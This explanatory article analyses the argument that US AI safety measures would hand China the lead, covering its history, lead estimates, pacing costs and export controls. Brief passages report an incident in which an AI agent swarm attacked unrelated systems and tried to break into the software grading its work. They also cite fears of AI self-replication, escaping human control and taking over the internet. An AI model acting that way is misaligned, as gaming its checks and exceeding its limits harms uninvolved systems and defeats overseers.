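# "If we slow down, China wins": the race argument against AI safety measures

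## What the argument says and who has made it

The race argument is that the United States should not slow or regulate artificial intelligence (AI), because doing so would let China take the lead. American politicians, technology companies and investors have made it in some form since at least 2018. They first used it against privacy and competition law, and later against safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development, and President Donald Trump refused, citing the contest with China.

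Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Safety measures would cost the United States its lead in AI.
2. China would not slow down in return.
3. Losing the lead to China is worse than the risks of going fast.

Conclusion: the United States should not adopt the safety measures.

The conclusion depends on all three claims. If a measure barely slows development, it hardly matters whether China copies it. If China would slow down too, the gap between the two countries stays roughly the same. And if AI that nobody can control is a worse outcome than a Chinese lead, even a measure that causes a long delay may be justified. People who make the argument seldom define "lead". It can mean how many months ahead one country's models are, or the ratio between the two countries' compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) that companies use to train and run models.

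The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, divides the same reasoning differently. Abiri asks whether the speed gained from deregulation produces a lasting lead, whether rules slow innovation, and whether racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri leaves out how China would respond, taking the contest as given and testing the argument on its own terms. The usual version of the argument doesn't address whether a lead would last, and this matters because a lead that rivals can erase within months is a poor reason to give up a permanent safeguard.

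### Four different targets

Speakers aim the argument at measures that have little in common, and the premise about cost is much stronger against some than against others.

Light rules require companies to assess risks, publish the results, report incidents or let outsiders test their models. Complying takes staff time and may delay a release. The race argument works against these rules only if they slow American companies enough to erase their lead over China, which is unlikely for a reporting requirement.

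The usual complaint about state laws is that there are too many of them. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would let China surge ahead. But this complaint supports having one national standard at least as much as it supports having no standard.

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. Whether this would let China win depends on how long the delay is and how far ahead the United States is to begin with.

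The premise is strongest when applied to a full pause. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, any American lead eventually runs out, however large. But this near-certainty is about a pause, and it is a mistake to use it as an argument against a testing requirement.

### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the idea, says American fears of losing to China began with that plan. Companies soon used those fears to argue against restrictions. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

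The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It recommended more research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. The fear of China was by then official, but the commission drew a different conclusion from it, that the US should spend more and make it harder for China to catch up. In October 2022 the Biden administration acted on the second part with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

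Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the premise about stakes in a July 2024 op-ed for *The Washington Post*. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian states would, and that there was no third option. The op-ed called for better security at AI labs, more infrastructure and new international norms, and did not use the premise to argue against safety rules.

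The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz did use it that way, in the same year. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have made developers of powerful models test them for safety before release. According to Transformer, the firm paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but the reason he gave was that it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them.

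Under Trump the argument became federal policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pointed to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned about authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda.

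OpenAI's submission to the White House followed in March. Abiri quotes its warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one attached to every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In May Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. Its proposals include removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules.

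### State laws and preemption

The most ambitious attempt to turn the argument into law relied on preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The vote shows that the argument alone was not enough to pass a ban that offered nothing in place of the state laws it would have blocked, though it is hard to read the vote as a considered judgement on China.

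Trump then tried an executive order, telling the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By December 2026 the dispute had moved on to what states should get in exchange for federal preemption. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the newer proposals "at least offer something in return", but still opposes all but the narrowest override of state rules on frontier models. Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to shield companies from being sued.

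Even the Trump administration has not always put speed first. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. But in the same month, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Since no AI safety statute existed, it had to use export control law, a far blunter tool than the safety rules it had declined to write.

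### The test of September 2026

Until 2026 the leading AI companies mostly supported the race argument, or at least did not oppose it. As late as May, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* gave the company's position as "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei kept this view but still asked the industry to slow down.

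Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had changed his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to break into the software grading its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

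The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, since competition law can forbid rivals to coordinate.
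3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The size of the lead over China limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of the essay, sets out the relevant passage, which says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. A six-month lead, for example, would allow at most six months of caution. Amodei also agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". He therefore accepts nearly all of the premise about stakes, and does not count on China to slow down unprompted. But he denies that every safety measure means losing the lead, and thinks the United States should use some of its lead to slow down.

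Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, agreed too, and Garekar reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did as well. Support extended well beyond executives, and Stanciuc notes that in July 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. The most prominent dissenter in the industry was Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the risks overblown.

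Trump answered on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he allowed for guardrails without naming any, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things "that won't happen". The next day, on a call with Huang, he said of the warnings, "It's a hoax." This is a different argument from the one with three premises, because someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary has nothing to weigh against a Chinese lead and so needs no further argument for the third premise.

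House Speaker Mike Johnson made a more standard version of the argument. He told interviewers on the 13th that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Two days later, he said that a moratorium would hand China the advantage and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in China's *Global Times*. But Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Johnson's reply therefore works as an objection to a pause but hardly addresses Amodei's plan.

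Sacks, by now co-chairman of a White House advisory council, wrote instead that the companies set the pace themselves, so they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He offered to support any company that held back a model it found frightening. This fits badly with the race argument, because a slowdown shrinks the American lead by the same amount whether companies choose it or Congress orders it. Sacks could reply that one cautious company doesn't threaten the national lead because its rivals will carry on, but Amodei asked for coordination because of that problem.

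Bessent is the official most alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese lead, but he has also explored talks with Beijing. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he stated the premise about stakes about as strongly as possible, saying that if China were to pull away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). That same month, just after the administration had "flatly rejected" calls to slow down, he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials, according to Curi and Caputo's report for Axios, *Scoop* (2026). By early October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while granting that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary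 Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

Democrats mostly sided with the executives. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, called for decisive action to slow the pace, though neither he nor Johnson offered concrete steps. Some commentators took the opposite view, including Leavy (2026), who made the race argument in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Parts of the plan survived the refusal. Late in September the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks) advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators. Both appear in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the follow-up essay of November, which outlines a federal law on five principles:

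- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing

Amodei did not change his position on a pause. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because AI's benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. So even the best-known corporate advocate of slowing down uses the race argument against a pause, the measure for which the argument's premise that safety measures slow AI development is hardest to dispute.

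### Whose interest it serves

Critics have long said that the argument is popular because companies profit from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, documents its use against laws unrelated to AI safety. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing, which a journalist photographed, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper presenting antitrust bills as a threat to national security. A group of former defence officials made a similar case in a letter, and *Politico* later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

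Drawing on a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, Transformer describes how AI companies have also used the idea of a race. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (a crash programme to build human-level AI) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large defence contracts. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said that people can get anything done by attaching the word China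 to it.

The argument's conclusion changes easily with the speaker's business, which is probably the most telling thing about it. Nvidia and Anthropic both cite competition with China, but Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, says that America wins by keeping chips from them.

But people question motives on every side of this debate. David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to lock in an early lead over newer firms, and of fearing lawsuits if an Anthropic model enabled a damaging cyberattack. Karpf (2026), writing from the opposite political side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a limit on the speed of AI development. Trump found the executives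 suspicious because regulation would ruin them, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's allegation. Transformer also has an interest, and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic.

A speaker's self-interest doesn't show that any of the argument's three premises is false. A chip company's profits have no bearing on how far behind Chinese models are or on what Beijing would do if American labs slowed down, and Transformer itself grants that some who make the argument are sincere and have legitimate concerns. But the record of self-interest is a good reason not to take the premises on a company's word, especially when the company uses them in arguments about copyright or antitrust.

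## Would safety measures cost the United States its lead?

Whether a safety measure would end the United States' lead depends on how large the lead is and how much the measure would reduce it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, while the United States has roughly nine or ten times China's compute. Rules on testing and disclosure would shorten the lead by a few days, and a pause of several years would eliminate it. Measures between these extremes are harder to judge.

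### The lead in months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models) into a single score and measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In the spring, CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro, a new DeepSeek model, about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method from school testing, in which a model of ability θ has a σ(θ − δ) chance of completing a task of difficulty δ, where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.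 On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of only two months, and the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private results are probably the better guide. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, and when it tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its V4 benchmarks before it saw any results, and its next evaluation found a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*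 (2026) found that the June model performed about as well as an American model from the previous December, and in hacking about as well as one from February. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Some observers think even that is out of date. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead "may have collapsed". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. British and American government testers still found a gap in hacking ability. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 got on average to step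 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress than it used to.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put it at 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages can't be converted into months. Stanford has usually taken its comparison from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and Arena scores have no natural zero. If the top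 score is 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, so users prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. Models that are this close in conversation can still differ greatly on hard tasks.

Even figures in months are rough. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. But it calculates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. All these comparisons also cover only released models, so they don't measure how far ahead companies' internal models are.

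### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

American worries about losing the lead grew sharply in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had released in preview only four months earlier. Reports that R1 had cost under $6 million to train contributed to a one-day fall of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's market value.

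That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. It covers V3's final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is a poor guide to what it costs to run a company that can produce such a model.

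R1 showed that a laboratory with far fewer chips could reproduce an American breakthrough within months, but it was weaker evidence that chips had stopped mattering. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2025 that efficiency gains like R1's had not made compute less important, and it expected the gap in capability to widen as export controls took hold (CNAS, 2025). By mid-2026 the gap had narrowed instead. DeepSeek did not stay ahead of its Chinese rivals, and in November 2025 CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. In early 2025 China seemed to have one company that could follow the frontier closely, and it now has several.

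### The lead in compute

The American lead in chips is much larger and looks more durable. In May 2026, Anthropic cited a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

China is only months behind with a tenth of American compute. One reason is that American companies divide their compute among themselves. *Why America Wins*, an earlier analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used this to explain how China could be three to six months behind with a fifth of American compute. Another reason is that ideas spread, which Epoch AI attributes to researchers who gossip or change jobs and to laboratories that rebuild a result once they know it is possible. Lennart Heim, in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, adds that a shortage of chips hurts a whole industry more than it hurts any single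 training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one good model and still have too few to run many experiments or serve many customers.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The Kimi model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored five points lower.

### What testing and disclosure would cost

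In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he equated with a lead of one or two years. He then considered the main requirements for the largest companies in that year's major bills: publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

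He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a company would spend $25 million on the same work and $25 billion or more on training a next-generation model, which makes testing about a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1%. He added another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The United States could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large. By his conversion of compute into time, that is a loss of three to six days.

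The estimate depends on several assumptions. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, his $25 million would be 1% of that before counting any delay, which is still small. He assumes a lead of one or two years, which is longer than any that evaluators have measured in actual models. He was also estimating the cost of the 2025 bills, which contained nothing like a limit on the pace of AI development. For those bills, his conclusion is hard to dispute, because even a cost ten times higher would shorten the lead by only a month or two.

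### What pacing would cost

Pacing needs a different calculation. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. He concedes that the lead in research is only a few months. He relies instead on the American advantage in compute, which is about 9 to 1 overall and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart.

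Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which fits speed growing with the square root of compute. By that rule, an American laboratory with this advantage could use only twice its rival's compute for research and still be 1.4 times as fast, leaving over 40% of its research compute for safety and security. The United States could also run far more AI than China, whatever happened to the research lead. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

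Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of the delay.

In estimating research speed, he assumes that both sides have equally capable models and that Chinese companies keep working separately. If Beijing pooled the chips of three or four of these companies, any single American laboratory would lose its edge. Smuggling or changes in export policy could also reduce the 9-to-1 ratio.

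A safety measure's stated length is a poor guide to the delay it causes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. The rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would cause a delay of only two or three days. Lifland stresses that the ranges around these medians are wide.

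The table shows how much of three possible leads would remain after such delays. The figures are illustrative and assume that China continues at its present speed and that American companies return to their old speed afterwards. The 24-month column uses the top of Alexander's range.

| Measure | Time lost | If the lead is 4 months | If the lead is 8 months | If the lead is 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
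| Costs that slow progress by 1% for a year | about 4 days | almost 4 months ahead | almost 8 months ahead | almost 24 months ahead |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days per model | 2 to 5 months | from 2 months ahead to 1 behind | 3 to 6 months ahead | 19 to 22 months ahead |
| Six-month delay | 6 months | 2 months behind | 2 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
| Three-year pause | 36 months | 32 months behind | 28 months behind | 12 months behind |

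The United States would clearly lose its lead if it alone paused for a long time, but not if it adopted only light safety rules. Whether pacing would lose the lead depends on a difference of a few months, and the evaluators disagree by about that much.

Lifland thinks the measures America could take without losing its lead are too weak. In his view, making the risk very small requires "many years of slowdown", and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". This supports the premise that safety measures would use up the American lead, and it is the most serious objection to the reassuring calculations above. Even so, he wants America to pause AI research soon and try very hard to reach a deal with China rather than race. It should resume only if those talks fail, he thinks, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

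### Copying and theft

The United States could lose its lead even without safety rules if a rival can copy American models. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's parameters or the secrets of how a company trained it, and says the leading companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. Slowing development would give them time to do that.

The cheaper method is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned in November that the practice could undercut the limits on chip sales. Later that month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that better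 defences against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the Chinese company Z.ai's next flagship model. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it suggests a good part of China's progress depended on access to American models.

If so, the table overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. A follower that learns from the leader's models has less to learn from when the leader slows. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) focus on this issue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling or spying, and ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. Nobody has measured the two shares well.

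In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulation would not make America lose the race. Chinese language models were weak and relied heavily on research published abroad, they wrote, and their developers faced chip shortages and strict censorship. They compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

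Their low opinion of Chinese models is now outdated, because Chinese companies produce systems that only the newest American ones clearly beat. The point about chips has held up well, and the delays at Z.ai fit the slipstream comparison. But the comparison also implies that Chinese companies could stay close for a long time with less effort, as a rider in a slipstream can.

### Export controls

Many people who fear a Chinese lead would rather slow China than the United States. Export controls widen the gap without slowing American labs, and a wider gap leaves more time for caution. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the US government has closed the loopholes in its controls and curbed distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the second, the government has not acted, Chinese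 models are only a few months behind, and companies on both sides feel pressure to skip safety work.

Chip policy can change America's compute advantage far more than safety rules can. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Large-scale legal sales would cut that to about twice as much. When Alexander converts compute into time, the drop from ten to two shortens America's lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with a few days for the safety bills. He notes that David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation because of the race, also worked to loosen chip export controls, and it is difficult to hold both positions out of concern for the lead.

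There is a serious case against the controls:

- They may push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Alexander replies that China has always meant to do this, and Anthropic points out that its big investment programmes started years before the controls.
- Scarcity may force Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander answers that American researchers are looking for the same savings, and that Chinese models have not proved more efficient for the compute they use.
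- A very large American lead might frighten Beijing into a crash programme. Anyone who wants a small lead for this reason, Alexander remarks, can't also object that safety rules would shrink it.
- The controls leak. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies have rented banned chips in other countries' data centres. Heim's view is that controls raise costs and slow China down, but cannot stop it completely.

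In December 2025 Trump moved to loosen export controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 his administration tightened them elsewhere. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Data centres abroad now need a licence for advanced chips that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

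The Business Times' sources said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports similar pressure on other developers. If these forecasts are right, one chip rule could lengthen the US lead by about as many months as the waiting period in the table would shorten it.

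### Open-weight models

Meta applied the race argument to open-weight models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that keeping American models closed would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage, because China could steal the models anyway. By this argument, the world would then build on somebody else's free models.

Chinese companies now publish some of the world's most capable open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and Kimi K3 scored higher in hacking a month later. Alibaba has said that it will publish the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, according to NDTV. Safety law did not cause this, since no federal law restricted American open-weight models and Newsom vetoed the California bill that Meta and others had opposed. American companies mostly chose to keep their best models closed, and in 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that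 Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

Zuckerberg's argument is stronger about customers than about the frontier. If a rule barred American open-weight releases today, developers who want a free model would be left with mainly Chinese ones, which CAISI found offer weaker protection. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and never refused when testers asked it to build working attacks on software. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, wherever it was made.

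Releasing models openly works against the United States' lead. When an American company publishes its best model, Chinese laboratories get it the same day and don't need to distil or steal it.

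## Would China race on if the United States slowed?

China would probably keep developing AI as fast as it could if the United States slowed down alone. Its government wants Chinese companies to lead the field, and its state media have presented American calls to slow down as a way of holding China back. It is much less certain whether China would also refuse a limit that applied to both countries and that each could check, because neither government has proposed one. People who make the race argument often assume it would, taking its likely response to a slowdown by the United States alone as proof.

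### What China already requires

Competition with America hasn't stopped China from regulating AI. In 2023 seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public. The measures exempt research and tools that a company uses only internally. If a service could sway public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots, the company has to do the following:

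1. Check the training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company can't use any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. Carry out a security assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts 1,000 of them to the model and needs acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. But it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, so it can't pass by avoiding everything sensitive.
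3. File with the regulator. The CAC's provincial office tests the model and sends the application to the national office. The company also files a description of its algorithm. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.
4. Label the output. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata.

The test figures come from a document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination and breaches of trade secrets and privacy. The list doesn't include a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Elsewhere the document advises caution with AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test for these abilities.

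The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, covers these dangers more directly. It describes a future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. A second version, a year later, gave more space to the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The framework is voluntary. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI commits the state only in general terms to better risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no threshold at which a company must stop training a model.

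Chinese developers do some testing for catastrophic risks but publish little of it. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic ones that December. The most thorough public work has come from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's red lines, although most were persuasive enough to reach its warning zone. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on safety and gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba no better than a D. The American companies xAI and Meta also got Ds, and the best grade was a C+.

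China's AI rules are weak evidence that it would slow down, because a censorship test changes what a model says but has little effect on how fast the next one improves. The rules do show that Beijing will make its companies wait for approval when it cares about the risk, and that it has an office able to block a release. If the leadership decided to limit frontier models, it would already have much of the regulatory system it needed.

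### What officials and scientists say

President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility" to ensure this, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". But it is easy for Xi to call for human control, since nearly every AI company claims to want it too.

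An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, went further in mid-November. In *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. On 27 November, a week after Xi and Trump met again, the journal's website repeated the passage in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

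Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026). Others may read it as the journal's own opinion, not a change in policy. The practical proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing wants countries to build trust by starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article attacks export controls and small groups of countries that bypass the United Nations, and it doesn't call for slower development.

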